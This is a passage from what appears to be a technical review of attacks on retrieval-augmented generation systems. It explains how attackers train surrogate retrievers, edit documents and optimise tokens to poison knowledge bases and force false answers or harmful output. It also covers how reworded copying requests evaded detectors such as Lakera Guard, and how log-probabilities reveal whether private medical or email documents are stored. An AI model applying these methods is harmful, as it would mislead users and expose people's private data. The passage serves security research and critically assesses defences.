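The researchers tested the surrogates on 100 factual questions and 100 questions about controversial topics. The table shows what share of the target's top three results also appeared in the surrogate's top three. Both targets had been fine-tuned on MS MARCO.

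| Target retriever | Questions | After first stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Condenser | Factual | 26.7% | 58.7% |
| Contriever | Factual | 31.3% | 53.3% |
| Co-Condenser | Controversial | 48.0% | 88.3% |
| Contriever | Controversial | 50.0% | 97.0% |

These gains are large for 20 examples. The researchers don't say whether the examples were separate from the test questions. If they weren't, an attacker should expect a smaller improvement on new questions.

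The attacker then uses the surrogate to guide small edits to a document. A program uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to learn which words to replace with synonyms or with words from the question. It receives a reward when the surrogate's relevance score rises and when the generator's answer draws more heavily on the document, and a penalty if the document's meaning changes too much. The program changed 3 to 5% of the words on average.

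This training used the target's own language model as the generator, so an attacker would have to know which model the system uses and be able to run it on documents they choose.

Unlike *SilentRetrieval*, this experiment controls for relevance by starting every document outside the target's top three results. For factual questions, GPT-4o wrote documents containing a false answer, and the researchers discarded any that already ranked in the top three. The edits then moved about 65% of the remaining documents into the top three, in a collection of 8.8 million passages. For controversial topics the figure was 74 to 79%, but there the researchers tried several candidate documents until one reached the top three.

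The full attack succeeded on 40 to 47% of questions with Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o, all from 2024. Success meant a wrong answer to a factual question or a changed stance on a controversial one. The next table shows the results when the researchers removed parts of the method, with Co-Condenser as the retriever and Llama 3 8B as the generator.

| Version | Factual: document retrieved | Factual: attack succeeded | Controversial: document retrieved | Controversial: attack succeeded |
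|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 65% | 45% | 79% | 47% |
| Surrogate without second stage | 30% | 21% | 36% | 22% |
| No reward from the generator | 65% | 40% | 79% | 44% |

The second stage more than doubled the success rate, entirely by getting documents into the top three more often. Once there, a document swayed the generator about as often with either surrogate (69% and 70% of the time on factual questions, for example). Removing the generator's reward lowered the success rate by only 3 to 5 points, so an attacker who doesn't know the target's language model would lose little.

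A good surrogate therefore matters a great deal to this kind of attack, but a much simpler attack came close to the same result. Inserting a plain statement of the desired answer, with no surrogate or optimisation, succeeded on 40% of factual questions and 38% of controversial ones. The full method did 5 and 9 points better, respectively, but on 100 questions either difference could be due to chance. The gap is small partly because the full method discarded documents that already ranked in the top three, which a real attacker would keep.

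The researchers defend their method largely by arguing that its documents look natural. Annotators rated them as much more natural than documents containing explicit instructions to the generator, but nobody rated the plain statements.

Because the surrogate learns from the final list of documents, the attacker doesn't need to know how the system produced that list. The researchers also attacked two systems that combined Co-Condenser with BM25, one of which used Co-Condenser as a reranker. The attack succeeded on more than 40% of 50 questions against each system.

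### Will the system repeat its documents?

Both imitation attacks rely on the system printing its retrieved text on request. In a pilot test in March 2025, Chen, Chen and colleagues tried this on ChatGPT with web search, and it reproduced passages that matched the cited web pages word for word. That test covered only one product and is now a year and a half old. The main experiments in both papers used systems the researchers had built themselves, so they don't show whether current commercial systems would do the same.

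An operator could try to block such requests. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested their copying request against two detectors. A GPT-4 classifier caught it 90% of the time, and Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught it 100% of the time. After they reworded the request, the rates fell to 10% and 0%. A filter that compares each answer with the retrieved passages and blocks long verbatim copies might be harder to evade, because the attacker needs the same reply however the request is worded. But a system that displays its sources gives the attacker much of this information without any unusual request.

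### Using displayed sources to test edits

An attacker who can see the sources may not need a surrogate retriever at all. Sui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *CtrlRAG*, used the order of the displayed sources to decide which words to change. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Have a language model write a document containing the false claim, insert it and ask the target question. Start again if the document doesn't appear among the sources.
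2. For each word, insert a copy of the document without that word and repeat the question. If the copy ranks at least as high as the original, mark the word as replaceable.
3. Have a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks, suggest replacements for the marked words.
4. Test combinations of the replacements and keep the highest-ranking version that still contains the false claim.

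The test in step 2 is quite sensitive because both versions are in the collection at once. Suppose the original has a similarity of 0.71 to the question, the shortened copy has 0.72, and the nearest other passages have 0.65 and 0.80. If the attacker replaced the original with the copy, the copy would take the original's position in the list, and the attacker would see no change. With both in the list, the copy appears above the original, so the attacker learns that removing the word helped, but not by how much.

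Some systems show their sources in no meaningful order, so an attacker learns only whether a document was retrieved. In an extended abstract, Sui, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a variant for this case, in which the attacker looks for the smallest change that gets the document retrieved.

Sui and colleagues report success rates of up to 90% against commercial generators such as GPT-4o, using five documents per question in MS MARCO. This is 30% better than the best competing attack. Zou and colleagues had already reached 91% on the same collection by copying the question, so the size of this advantage probably depends on the experimental setup. The search also begins only after a document has been retrieved, so some of the successful documents might have worked without editing.

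Retrieving more passages, so that the five poisoned ones made up less of the context, reduced the attack's success rate to 40%. Filtering documents against what the language model already knew reduced it to 12%, but the system then answered only 76.7% of ordinary questions correctly.

The procedure can require many tests. For a 40-word document, step 2 alone needs 40 shortened copies and about as many queries, or about 200 queries for five such documents. If 10 words are replaceable and the language model generates three options for each, step 4 has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations. No attacker could test them all on a live system, so the search has to be limited to a few words or a few options.

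The attacker also has to wait for the system to index each new version. That may take seconds for a shared folder, but an edit to a public web page has no effect until the system's crawler revisits it.

### Searching with vectors from a commercial interface

A company that sells an embedding model usually keeps the weights private, but its customers can send text and receive the vectors. An attacker who knows which model the target uses can calculate from those vectors exactly how similar a draft document is to a question. *TROPT* includes such an attack on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a model from 2024.

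The attacker has 61 sample questions about Harry Potter and wants malicious passages to appear in the results for other questions on that subject. Each passage is a fixed malicious text followed by optimised tokens. As in GASLITE, the attacker tries to bring the passage's vector close to the average vector of the sample questions. The attacker has no gradients for choosing replacement tokens, so they use random search, a method borrowed from attacks on chatbots. They change some tokens at random, request a vector for the new passage, and keep the change if the vector is more similar to the average.

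The researchers inserted 10 such passages into MS MARCO's 8 million and tested 62 new questions. They ran a parallel attack on E5, an open retriever, using GASLITE with full access to its gradients. On the two models, at least one poisoned passage appeared in the top ten results for 72 to 76% of questions. The malicious texts appeared considerably less often without the optimised tokens, so their relevance to Harry Potter alone cannot explain the result.

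The search using only vectors did about as well as the one using gradients, since the difference of four percentage points is only two or three questions. However, the two attacks had different targets, and E5 may be harder to fool. Gradients seem to make the search more efficient. *TROPT* also compares 14 search methods on four open embedding models, giving each method the same amount of computation, and the three best all use gradients.

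The result also shows how much an attacker can gain by querying the right model. Direct transfer of token-optimised passages reached fewer than 1% of questions, although that attack had many more subjects to cover. The attacker must still identify the embedding model correctly, because the vectors come from the vendor and do not show which model a particular system uses.

### Queries, rate limits and monitoring

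The four attacks place very different demands on the target, and different parties would be in a position to notice them.

| Attack | What the attacker observes | Queries to the RAG system during preparation | Documents inserted during preparation | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlippedRAG | Retrieved text copied into answers | No limit assumed; the experiment's data had about 500 questions | None | The system's operator |
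| The Silent Saboteur | Retrieved documents, in order | About 6,860 to train the surrogate | Sometimes several candidates | The system's operator |
| CtrlRAG | Displayed sources and their order | At least one for each word tested, and more for the replacements | At least one for each word tested | The operator and the site that hosts the documents |
| TROPT | Vectors from the embedding vendor | None | None | The vendor |

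A rate limit would slow the imitation attacks more than it would stop them. Collecting the data for *The Silent Saboteur* would take about ten weeks at 100 questions a day, or one week at 1,000. The attacker could also split the questions among several accounts. Most of the questions go into the first stage, which mainly teaches general relevance, so public training data might replace much of that stage. In FlippedRAG, a surrogate already trained on such data shifted 31% of answers on average before it had learned anything from the target.

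Once trained, an imitation surrogate can also be reused to guide edits to any number of documents until the operator changes the retriever. CtrlRAG has to start a new search for each document. At 200 queries per question, which covers only the word-removal tests in the example above, after 35 questions CtrlRAG would use more queries than *The Silent Saboteur* needs for training. But for an attacker interested in a single question, CtrlRAG needs far fewer queries.

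Monitoring seems more promising than rate limits, at least against the first three attacks. Thousands of requests to print retrieved text would be an obvious pattern even if each one got past a detector. *FlippedRAG* tested detection only on individual requests, so its results don't show how well an operator could detect the attack from an account's whole history. CtrlRAG would be even easier to notice, because dozens of nearly identical documents would arrive while someone repeated the same question.

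The system's operator cannot see the attack through the embedding interface until the finished passages arrive. The vendor would see the requests, but their volume alone might not stand out. If each of the 10 passages took 10,000 trials, an invented but plausible number, the attacker would request 100,000 vectors, as many as an ordinary customer needs to index 100,000 passages. To detect the attack, the vendor would have to notice that the texts were almost identical and ended in gibberish.

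## Writing documents for an unseen generator with another model's token probabilities

A poisoned document that reaches the first few results still has to change the generator's answer. An attacker who can't see inside the target's generator can test drafts on an open language model, used as a surrogate generator, and read the probabilities it assigns to the right and wrong answers. The attacker gets exact probabilities without querying the target, but they may differ from the target's own. In the published tests, documents tuned on one generator lost most of their advantage on another.

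### Ranking drafts by the likelihood of an answer

Let P(a | q, d) be the probability that a model gives answer a after reading question q and document d. The attacker supplies the answer, so the model can score it in one pass through the network. The attacker can then rank drafts by this probability or its logarithm, looking for the draft that makes the correct answer least likely or the one that makes a chosen false answer most likely.

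These two rules can pick different drafts. In the earlier example, a bridge opened in 1932 and the attacker wants the system to say 1937. The probabilities are invented.

| Document | P(1932) | ln P(1932) | P(1937) | ln P(1937) | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine passage | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.02 | −3.91 | 1932 |
| Draft A | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.20 | −1.61 | 1932 |
| Draft B | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.55 | −0.60 | 1937 |

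With draft A, the other half of the probability is scattered over many answers, none above 0.30. An attacker minimizing the correct answer's probability would choose draft A, and the system would still output 1932. An attacker maximizing the false answer's probability would choose draft B, and the attack would succeed.

The target's generator might also assign different probabilities than the attacker's. If it gave 1932 a probability of 0.60 after reading draft B, the attack would fail, and the attacker would have had no warning. Log-probabilities from the target would remove this uncertainty, but only some systems provide them.

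### Separate objectives for retrieval and generation

Tan and colleagues' gray-box attacker has the retriever's weights and little else, and wants the system to produce harmful text, or to mention a particular brand whatever the question. In the results below, success means harmful output, which a generator's safety training should prevent, not a wrong answer to a factual question.

Each poisoned document has three parts, R ⊕ T ⊕ G. The attacker writes T, which states what the generator should do, and then optimises the other two parts around it. R is meant to get the document retrieved. The attacker finds it with HotFlip, as in Zhong and colleagues' attack, but uses documents from another collection in place of sample questions, which the attacker doesn't have. G is meant to make the generator comply with T. The attacker optimises it on several open language models to raise the average likelihood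 of the desired output across them, in the hope that it will also work on a model outside the set.

The two searches affect each other because any change to G also moves the document's vector. Tan and colleagues therefore alternate, improving R for a few steps with G fixed, then G with R fixed. They had first tried optimizing only the likelihood of the final output, which barely worked. One likely reason is that a document the retriever doesn't return has no influence on the output, so the output can't guide the search.

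| Version | Natural Questions: retrieved | Natural Questions: succeeded | MS MARCO: retrieved | MS MARCO: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single objective | 7.0% | 4.6% | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| Alternating objectives | 87.4% | 76.5% | 82.5% | 72.9% |
| Alternating, without R's objective | 4.1% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Alternating, without G | 91.5% | 0.0% | 86.7% | 0.0% |

Including G lowered retrieval by about four points, so the two aims conflict only slightly. The success rates of 73 to 77% are well above every result on an unseen generator, so they probably come from a generator that the attacker had used in the optimisation.

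The retrieval part of the attack worked well on unseen collections. Tan and colleagues optimised documents on Natural Questions or MS MARCO and inserted them into other collections, including HotpotQA and sets of finance questions and Quora questions. The retriever returned these documents for 70 to 77% of queries. The attacker still had the target's own retriever, so this shows only that the attacker doesn't need to know what the collection contains.

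Success rates fell much more when the attack moved to an unseen generator. The next table gives the rates on Natural Questions for each set of models the attacker used to optimise G.

| Target generator | LLaMA-2-7B only | Vicuna-7B only | Several models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 37.9% | 36.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 38.7% | 31.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.0% | 17.1% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | – | – | 26.4% |
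| GPT-4 | – | – | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | – | 2.9% |

Using several surrogates beat using the better single one by 10 to 21 points on every target where Tan and colleagues compared them. They also conclude that the attack works best when the surrogate resembles the target. The gap between open and commercial generators fits this conclusion, but the comparisons among open generators hardly support it. LLaMA-2-7B worked about equally well as a surrogate for LLaMA-2-13B and Vicuna-13B, and for Vicuna-13B it was slightly better than Vicuna's own smaller version.

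All of these generators date from 2023 or early 2024. The low rates for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku are also weak evidence that these models would resist false facts. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse here too, but that training doesn't teach it to reject a document that gives the wrong year for a bridge.

### Alternative words from the attacker's own model

Li, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG*, do attack factual answers. Their method, TPARAG, needs the question, its correct answer and an open language model of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's model both rewrites the passages and scores them:

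1. Take the five genuine passages that the target retrieves for the question. Note the lowest similarity to the question among them, which becomes the standard that new passages must meet.
2. Have the attacker's model rewrite each passage so that it no longer supports the correct answer but otherwise stays close to the original. At every position, record the other tokens that the model considered most likely.
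3. Find the words in the rewritten passage that are of the same type as the correct answer, such as dates or people's names. Swap some of them for the recorded alternatives, changing at most 20% of the tokens, to make 20 candidates.
4. Discard candidates that are less similar to the question than the standard from step 1.
5. Keep the candidate that gives the correct answer the lowest probability on the attacker's model. Repeat for up to five rounds.

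The recorded alternatives are useful because they are plausible at that point in the sentence, according to the model's token probabilities. A gradient search over the whole vocabulary isn't restricted to plausible tokens and tends to produce gibberish.

Li, Zhang and Zhang test two levels of access. In the white-box setting, the attacker measures similarity in step 4 with the target's retriever. In the black-box setting, the attacker instead uses Sentence-BERT, a public embedding model from 2019. These labels describe only access to the retriever, because every generator probability comes from the attacker's model in both settings.

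The black-box attacker knows more than the name implies, because step 1 uses passages that the real system retrieved, which requires a system that displays its sources. Li, Zhang and Zhang also ran a version on Natural Questions in which the attacker's model writes the passages from the question alone. Averaged over four attacker models, the target then answered 65.5 questions in 100 correctly, compared with 58.5 when the attacker started from the real passages. But the effect varied by attacker model. Without the real passages, two models' attacks were less effective, by 11 and 23 questions in 100, and the other two models' attacks were slightly more effective.

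### A lowered likelihood is not a wrong answer

The target in the main experiments used Contriever and GPT-4o. Li, Zhang and Zhang attacked 100 questions from each of three collections, inserting five passages per question into a system that retrieved five. Their attack success rate counts passages, not answers. If d is a genuine passage, d̃ its poisoned replacement and s the similarity to the question, a passage succeeds when

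s(q, d̃) / s(q, d) > 1 and P(a | q, d̃) / P(a | q, d) < 1

The replacement has to be more similar to the question than the original and make the correct answer less likely. A fall in the correct answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.85 would be enough to meet the second condition. This is easy to achieve because the genuine passage often contains the correct answer, and nearly any passage without it would make that answer less likely. Li, Zhang and Zhang define the probability using the target's generator, but they discuss the resulting rate as success against the attacker's model. If they measured it on the attacker's model, their headline success rates involve no output from GPT-4o.

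They report GPT-4o's accuracy separately, as the number of answers that exactly match the reference. These are the results on Natural Questions with Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker's model:

| Setting | More similar to the question | Combined success rate | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | – | – | 67 |
| RAG system, no attack | – | – | 82 |
| Attack with Sentence-BERT | 79.0% | 79.0% | 65 |
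| Attack with the target's retriever | 99.4% | 99.2% | 71 |

Access to the real retriever raised the success rate by 20 points, yet the system gave six more correct answers than it did under the attack with a surrogate. With 100 questions, that difference could be due to chance, but the higher success rate clearly didn't produce anything close to 20 more wrong answers.

Nor is this one odd result. The next table averages the four attacker models.

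| Collection | Success rate, Sentence-BERT | Success rate, real retriever | Correct, no attack | Correct, Sentence-BERT | Correct, real retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 74.6% | 92.5% | 82 | 58.3 | 58.0 |
| TriviaQA | 67.3% | 75.0% | 97 | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| PopQA | 75.0% | 87.5% | 92 | 28.8 | 24.0 |

Across the three collections, attacking with the real retriever instead of a surrogate raised the success rate by about 13 points and reduced correct answers by about two in 100. Accuracy was lower with the real retriever in six of the 12 pairings of collection and attacker model, and higher in the other six. Tests on two other retrievers gave similar results. With the fine-tuned Contriever, the system answered 83 questions correctly under either attack. With ANCE, it answered 33 correctly under the surrogate attack and 39 under the white-box attack.

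Li, Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that the likelihood rate doesn't always match the effect on answers. They offer two reasons: the rate doesn't measure how far the probability falls, and GPT-4o may respond differently from the attacker's model. Their choice of which results to report could be another. They ran up to five rounds and reported the answers from the round with the highest combined success rate, although in the surrogate setting accuracy kept falling with further rounds. If the white-box version's combined success rate peaked in an early round, its passages would have had fewer rounds in which to become misleading.

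Attacker models with similar combined rates can also differ in how often the generator still answers correctly. On Natural Questions with Sentence-BERT, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B had nearly the same success rate (77.2% and 76.7%), but GPT-4o answered 68 questions correctly after reading Qwen2.5-3B's passages and only 45 after reading Mistral-7B's.

The accuracy figures need to be compared with GPT-4o's accuracy without documents. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o got 67 questions right without documents and 65 under the attack with Qwen2.5-7B and Sentence-BERT. That attack may have done little more than cancel the benefit of retrieval, since a generator that finds nothing useful in its passages can still answer from memory. On the other two collections, the passages must have misled GPT-4o, because it scored 94 on TriviaQA and 70 on PopQA without documents but only 56 and 28 under the same attack.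 An answer that isn't an exact match could also be a refusal or a correct answer in other words, so the figures don't measure how often the system repeated a falsehood.

Some evidence suggests that the surrogate's probabilities were useful. When Li, Zhang and Zhang gave the search more candidates, GPT-4o's accuracy fell further, while the passages became less similar to the question beyond 30 candidates. Since the search always chooses the passage with the lowest score on the attacker's model, a lower score there seems to have meant more errors from GPT-4o.

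The comparison with PoisonedRAG is harder to trust. When Li, Zhang and Zhang re-ran PoisonedRAG's white-box version, accuracy on Natural Questions was 83, one point higher than with no attack. Zou and colleagues had reported that the same method nearly always produced the false answer, so the re-run evidently differed from the original in some important way. TPARAG caused an average of 6 to 14 more errors per 100 questions than the black-box version, which did have an effect. With Gemma2-9B as the writer, however, PoisonedRAG caused more errors than TPARAG on two of the three collections.

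Retrieving 15 passages instead of five surrounds the poisoned passages with genuine text. With Qwen2.5-7B and Sentence-BERT, this raised accuracy from 56 to 89 on TriviaQA, from 65 to 74 on Natural Questions and from 28 to 34 on PopQA. PopQA includes many obscure subjects, so the gain may have been smaller there because the additional passages contained less to contradict the poisoned ones.

### Optimising for both models at once

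Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Joint-GCG*, start from the most access an attacker could have. Their attacker has the weights of both the retriever and the generator, and also sees the other passages that the system retrieves. The attacker inserts one document per question and optimises 32 tokens in it to produce a chosen false answer. The search minimises

L = (1 − α) · L_gen + α · L_ret

where L_ret is the negative cosine similarity between the document and the question, and L_gen is the negative log-probability of the false answer given everything retrieved. L_gen counts only while the document is among the retrieved passages.

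The weight α depends on how safe the document's rank is:

α = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−P)), with P = (similarity of the poisoned document − similarity of the best genuine passage) / average gap between neighbouring results

Suppose the best genuine passage has a similarity of 0.70 and neighbouring results are 0.02 apart on average. A poisoned document at 0.74 has P = 2 and α ≈ 0.12, so the search mostly optimizes the document for the generator. If its similarity falls to 0.68, P = −1 and α ≈ 0.73, and the search shifts back towards optimizing for retrieval.

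The two models' gradients can't be combined directly because each model has its own vocabulary and splits text into tokens differently. Wang and colleagues first express each retriever token as a combination of generator tokens. They then distribute the retriever's gradient over the characters of the text and average it within each generator token.

Wang and colleagues tested two retrievers (Contriever and BGE), two generators (Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B) and three collections, and judged success by substring matching. On the models used in the optimisation, the attack succeeded 87 to 99% of the time, averaging 95%. The same documents without optimised tokens succeeded 44% of the time. Joint optimisation contributed little of this improvement, since Tan and colleagues' method averaged 91% when Wang and colleagues ran it on the retriever first and then the generator.

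### How much carries over

Using MS MARCO and BGE, Wang and colleagues then tested the finished documents on a generator that the attacker hadn't used. The method labelled "separate" comes from Tan and colleagues.

| Optimised on | Method | Success on Llama 3 | Success on Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 31% | 27% |
| Llama 3 | Joint | 87% | 41% |
| Qwen2 | Joint | 41% | 92% |
| Llama 3 | Separate | 84% | 35% |
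| Qwen2 | Separate | 41% | 92% |

Unoptimised documents already reached 27 to 31%, so optimisation accounts for only part of the 41% transfer rate. For Qwen2, optimisation on the model itself added 65 points, and optimisation on Llama 3 added 14. For Llama 3, optimisation on the model itself added 56 points, and optimisation on Qwen2 added 10. About a fifth of the gain therefore transferred to the other generator.

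On GPT-4o, the optimisation raised the success rate by 2 points. Wang and colleagues call this a noticeable increase and say that earlier methods had achieved none, but a change that small could easily be chance. Their best result on any unseen generator was 57%, which must come from a pairing other than the two in the table. We can't tell from that figure alone how much the optimisation contributed, because a plainly written false document can also succeed quite often.

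Retrieval carried over better, though most documents were retrieved even without optimisation. With Llama 3 as the generator, Contriever returned 96% of the documents optimised with BGE, compared with 98% without optimisation. BGE returned 87% of those optimised with Contriever, compared with 70% without optimisation. The tokens tuned on BGE thus did not improve retrieval on Contriever and may have slightly harmed it, while those tuned on Contriever appear to have raised retrieval on BGE by 17 points.

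Most of those 17 points may not have come from Contriever's gradients. Wang and colleagues also tested documents whose tokens they had optimised for the generator alone, and BGE returned 84% of those. Tokens that make a false answer more likely probably concern the subject of the question, which would help any retriever find the document. These results cover only retrieval, so they don't show how often the answer changed after switching retrievers.

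Jointly optimised documents transferred at least as well as separately optimised ones in both directions between generators, and one or two points better between retrievers. Joint optimisation therefore does not appear to tie a document more closely to its two source models, even though every token has to suit both. The evidence is thin, because the comparison covers only two open generators and two retrievers. The transfer losses more likely arise because both methods choose tokens by one generator's gradients and probabilities.

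On the project's website, Wang and colleagues report results for a defence called SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of the generator's input, changes random characters in each and combines the answers. On MS MARCO, it reduced the joint attack's success rate from 87–96% to 41–56%, not far above the 27–51% that the unoptimised documents achieved without the defence. This is further evidence that the optimised tokens have to reach the generator almost intact.

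### Passages the attacker cannot see

The attacker also needs to know which passages the system retrieves, because L_gen measures the false answer's probability given all of them. To test how much this matters, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write substitute passages and optimised the documents against those. The attacker still had full access to both models. The table shows success rates on MS MARCO when the real system then retrieved its own passages.

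| Retriever and generator | Not optimised | Optimised with invented passages | Optimised with the real passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Llama 3 | 51% | 62% | 94% |
| Contriever, Qwen2 | 49% | 58% | 96% |
| BGE, Llama 3 | 31% | 41% | 87% |
| BGE, Qwen2 | 27% | 37% | 92% |

Optimisation added 53 points on average when the attacker knew the real passages and 10 when they didn't. Not knowing the surrounding text therefore weakened the attack about as much as not knowing the generator. Little of the loss came from retrieval. The system still returned all the poisoned documents with Contriever, and 84 to 89% of them with BGE, down from 99%.

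An attacker can reduce this problem by reading the sources that a system displays, as TPARAG's attacker does in step 1. TPARAG also scores each passage without the others in the context, which may make its passages less dependent on their neighbours, although Li, Zhang and Zhang didn't test this. Wang and colleagues still let their attacker know the real passages in the transfer tests between generators. They report no result for an attacker who has to guess both the generator and the text around the document. Such an attacker would presumably keep less than a fifth of the gain.

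## Finding out whether a document is stored, from the log-probabilities of Yes and No

In membership inference, the attacker already has a document, such as a patient's message to a doctor, and wants to know whether the system holds a copy. Anderson and colleagues put the document into a question and asked the generator whether the text appeared in its context. An ordinary user sees only the Yes or No answer, but a gray-box attacker also sees the log-probability the generator gave that word, which made false alarms much rarer in their tests. Attacks that ask several ordinary questions and read only the answers have since become about as accurate, so log-probabilities now matter most to an attacker who can ask very few questions or who faces a defence that suppresses the answer.

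### One question and one token

The question contains the document's text, so the retriever should return the stored copy if there is one. It did so for more than 95% of stored documents. The generator then receives the text in both the question and the retrieved passages, and usually answers Yes.

The attacker already has the document's text, so the attack reveals only that the document is stored. That can still be harmful. For example, finding a message in a clinic's collection suggests that its author was a patient. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a document's owner could use the attack legitimately, to show that someone's system is using the document without permission.

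The text-only attacker treats every Yes as a stored document. The gray-box attacker turns the log-probability back into a probability P and computes its logit:

logit(P) = ln(P / (1 − P))

The logit spreads out probabilities close to 0 or 1, where most of the answers lie. A Yes with a probability of 0.60 has a logit of 0.41, while 0.99 gives 4.60 and 0.999 gives 6.91. The attacker in these tests saw only the log-probability of the chosen word, so the researchers gave the other answer a fixed probability of 0.001. They then combined the logits into a single score using 40 classifiers, which they had trained on documents known to be in or out of the collection.

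They tested the attack on 10,000 patients' questions from the medical advice site HealthCareMagic and 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. They stored 8,000 documents from each set and left out the other 2,000. They ran the attack ten times, each time on 500 stored and 500 absent documents.

### Results by model and dataset

Two rates describe a yes-or-no attack:

true positive rate (TPR) = stored documents that the attacker labels as stored / all stored documents tested

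false positive rate (FPR) = absent documents that the attacker labels as stored / all absent documents tested

A gray-box attacker has a score for each document and can choose how high it must be to classify the document as stored. Raising this threshold lowers both the true-positive and false-positive rates. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random stored document scores higher than a random absent one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

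The table shows results for the question wording that worked best on average. The last column gives the TPR at a threshold that no absent document in the test exceeded.

| Generator | Data | TPR, text only | FPR, text only | AUC, text only | AUC, log-probabilities | TPR with no false positives, log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | Medical | 100% | 74% | 0.78 | 0.99 | 83% |
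| Llama 3 8B | Medical | 95% | 20% | 0.89 | 0.96 | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | Medical | 97% | 69% | 0.74 | 0.83 | 36% |
| Flan-UL2 | Enron | 100% | 56% | 0.82 | 0.96 | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | Enron | 91% | 38% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Enron | 92% | 44% | 0.78 | 0.81 | 22% |

Using log-probabilities instead of the Yes or No answer alone raised the average AUC from 0.80 to 0.90. The gain was largest with Flan-UL2. It answered Yes for most absent documents, so a Yes was weak evidence that a document was stored, but it gave Yes a clearly higher probability when the document was stored. With Llama and Mistral on the emails, log-probabilities raised the AUC by only 0.03 or 0.04. All three generators date from 2024 or earlier.

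The gain may be larger than these averages suggest. A text-only attack produces only two scores, Yes and No, so its AUC should be (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. On the medical data, this formula gives 0.875 for Llama, close to the reported 0.89, but 0.63 for Flan-UL2, far below the reported 0.78. Across all six rows, the reported rates imply an average text-only AUC of 0.73. Anderson and colleagues don't explain why their reported AUCs differ from these values.

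A text-only attacker can also trade false positives against false negatives, though only crudely, by rewording the question. Instructing Mistral to answer No if unsure lowered its FPR on the medical data from 69% to 10%, but also lowered its TPR from 97% to 42%. The same change lowered Flan-UL2's FPR only from 74% to 61%, and its TPR stayed at 100%.

### When few of the candidates are stored

Half of the documents in each test were in the collection. A real attacker may have a long list of candidates, very few of which are stored. In that case, the false positive rate matters far more than the AUC.

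Suppose the attacker has 10,000 medical messages and the system stores 100 of them. At Llama's text-only rates, the attack labels 95 of the 100 stored messages as stored, but also 1,980 (20%) of the 9,900 absent ones. Only about 5% of its positives (95 of 2,075) are correct. In the evenly split test, the same rates would make 83% of positives correct.

With log-probabilities, the attacker finds 73 of the 100. There were no false positives among the 500 absent documents tested, but a true FPR of 0.6% would still give that result about 5% of the time (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a 0.6% FPR, the attacker would get about 59 false positives along with the 73 correct ones, so 55% of positives would be right. The true FPR could be even higher if the classifiers were trained on some of the 500 documents.

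That estimate is pessimistic because the researchers in effect put the threshold just above the highest-scoring of 500 absent documents. A new absent document has about a 1 in 501 chance of scoring higher than all of them, which is an FPR of about 0.2%. That rate would give about 20 false positives, and 78% of positives would be right. So most of the gray-box attacker's positives are probably right, while nearly all of the text-only attacker's are wrong.

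The text-only attack is more useful when the attacker has a short list of documents to check. If the attacker thinks a particular email has a 50% chance of being in the collection, a Yes from Llama would raise that to 83%, assuming the medical rates apply. That would still be weak evidence for an owner who wanted to take the operator to court.

### How much do the labelled documents contribute?

Anderson and colleagues gave their gray-box attacker log-probabilities and labelled documents, neither of which the text-only attacker had. They didn't test the two separately, so log-probabilities alone may not explain the rise from 0.80 to 0.90.

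An attacker can easily get labeled examples of absent documents by writing new ones, which are certain not to be stored. Documents known to be stored are harder to find, but a system that cites its sources reveals some of them, and an attacker who can upload files can add others.

*Generating Is Believing* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes S²MIA, an attack that gives the system part of a document and compares the output with the original. The attacker measures the overlap with BLEU, a score based on how many words and phrases two texts share, and computes the output's perplexity from the target's token probabilities. If the generator is copying from a stored document, the overlap should be high and the perplexity low.

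With Natural Questions and Llama 2 7B, adding perplexity raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.89 with simple thresholds and from 0.81 to 0.88 with a trained classifier. The attacker had the same 2,000 labelled documents in every case, so the improvement came from the probabilities. This attack uses a whole passage of output, so the benefit could differ for a single Yes or No.

### Subtracting the influence of similar documents

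Similar documents can also make the generator answer Yes when the exact document isn't stored. For example, a medical collection may hold dozens of other messages about the same rash. In *DCMI*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2025) tried to cancel this effect by asking about the document twice.

The first question contains the original text and asks whether it is right, again with Yes or No as the answer. For the second, a language model replaces about 6% of the words, mostly adjectives and adverbs, with their opposites. The score is the difference between the two probabilities:

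score = P(Yes | q) − P(Yes | q′)

where q is the question with the original text and q′ the question with the altered text. The stored document supports the original and contradicts the altered version, so the probability of Yes should fall sharply. Documents that are merely similar don't contain the altered details, so they should support both versions about equally.

Gao and colleagues justify this by treating the answer as a weighted average over the retrieved documents:

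P(Yes | q) ≈ w₁ · P(Yes | q, d₁) + … + wₖ · P(Yes | q, dₖ)

The weights depend on each document's similarity to the question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stored document has a weight of 0.4 and three similar ones have 0.2 each. The stored document gives Yes a probability of 0.95 for the original text and 0.05 for the altered one, and each similar document gives 0.5 for both. Then

P(Yes | q) = 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68

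P(Yes | q′) = 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.32

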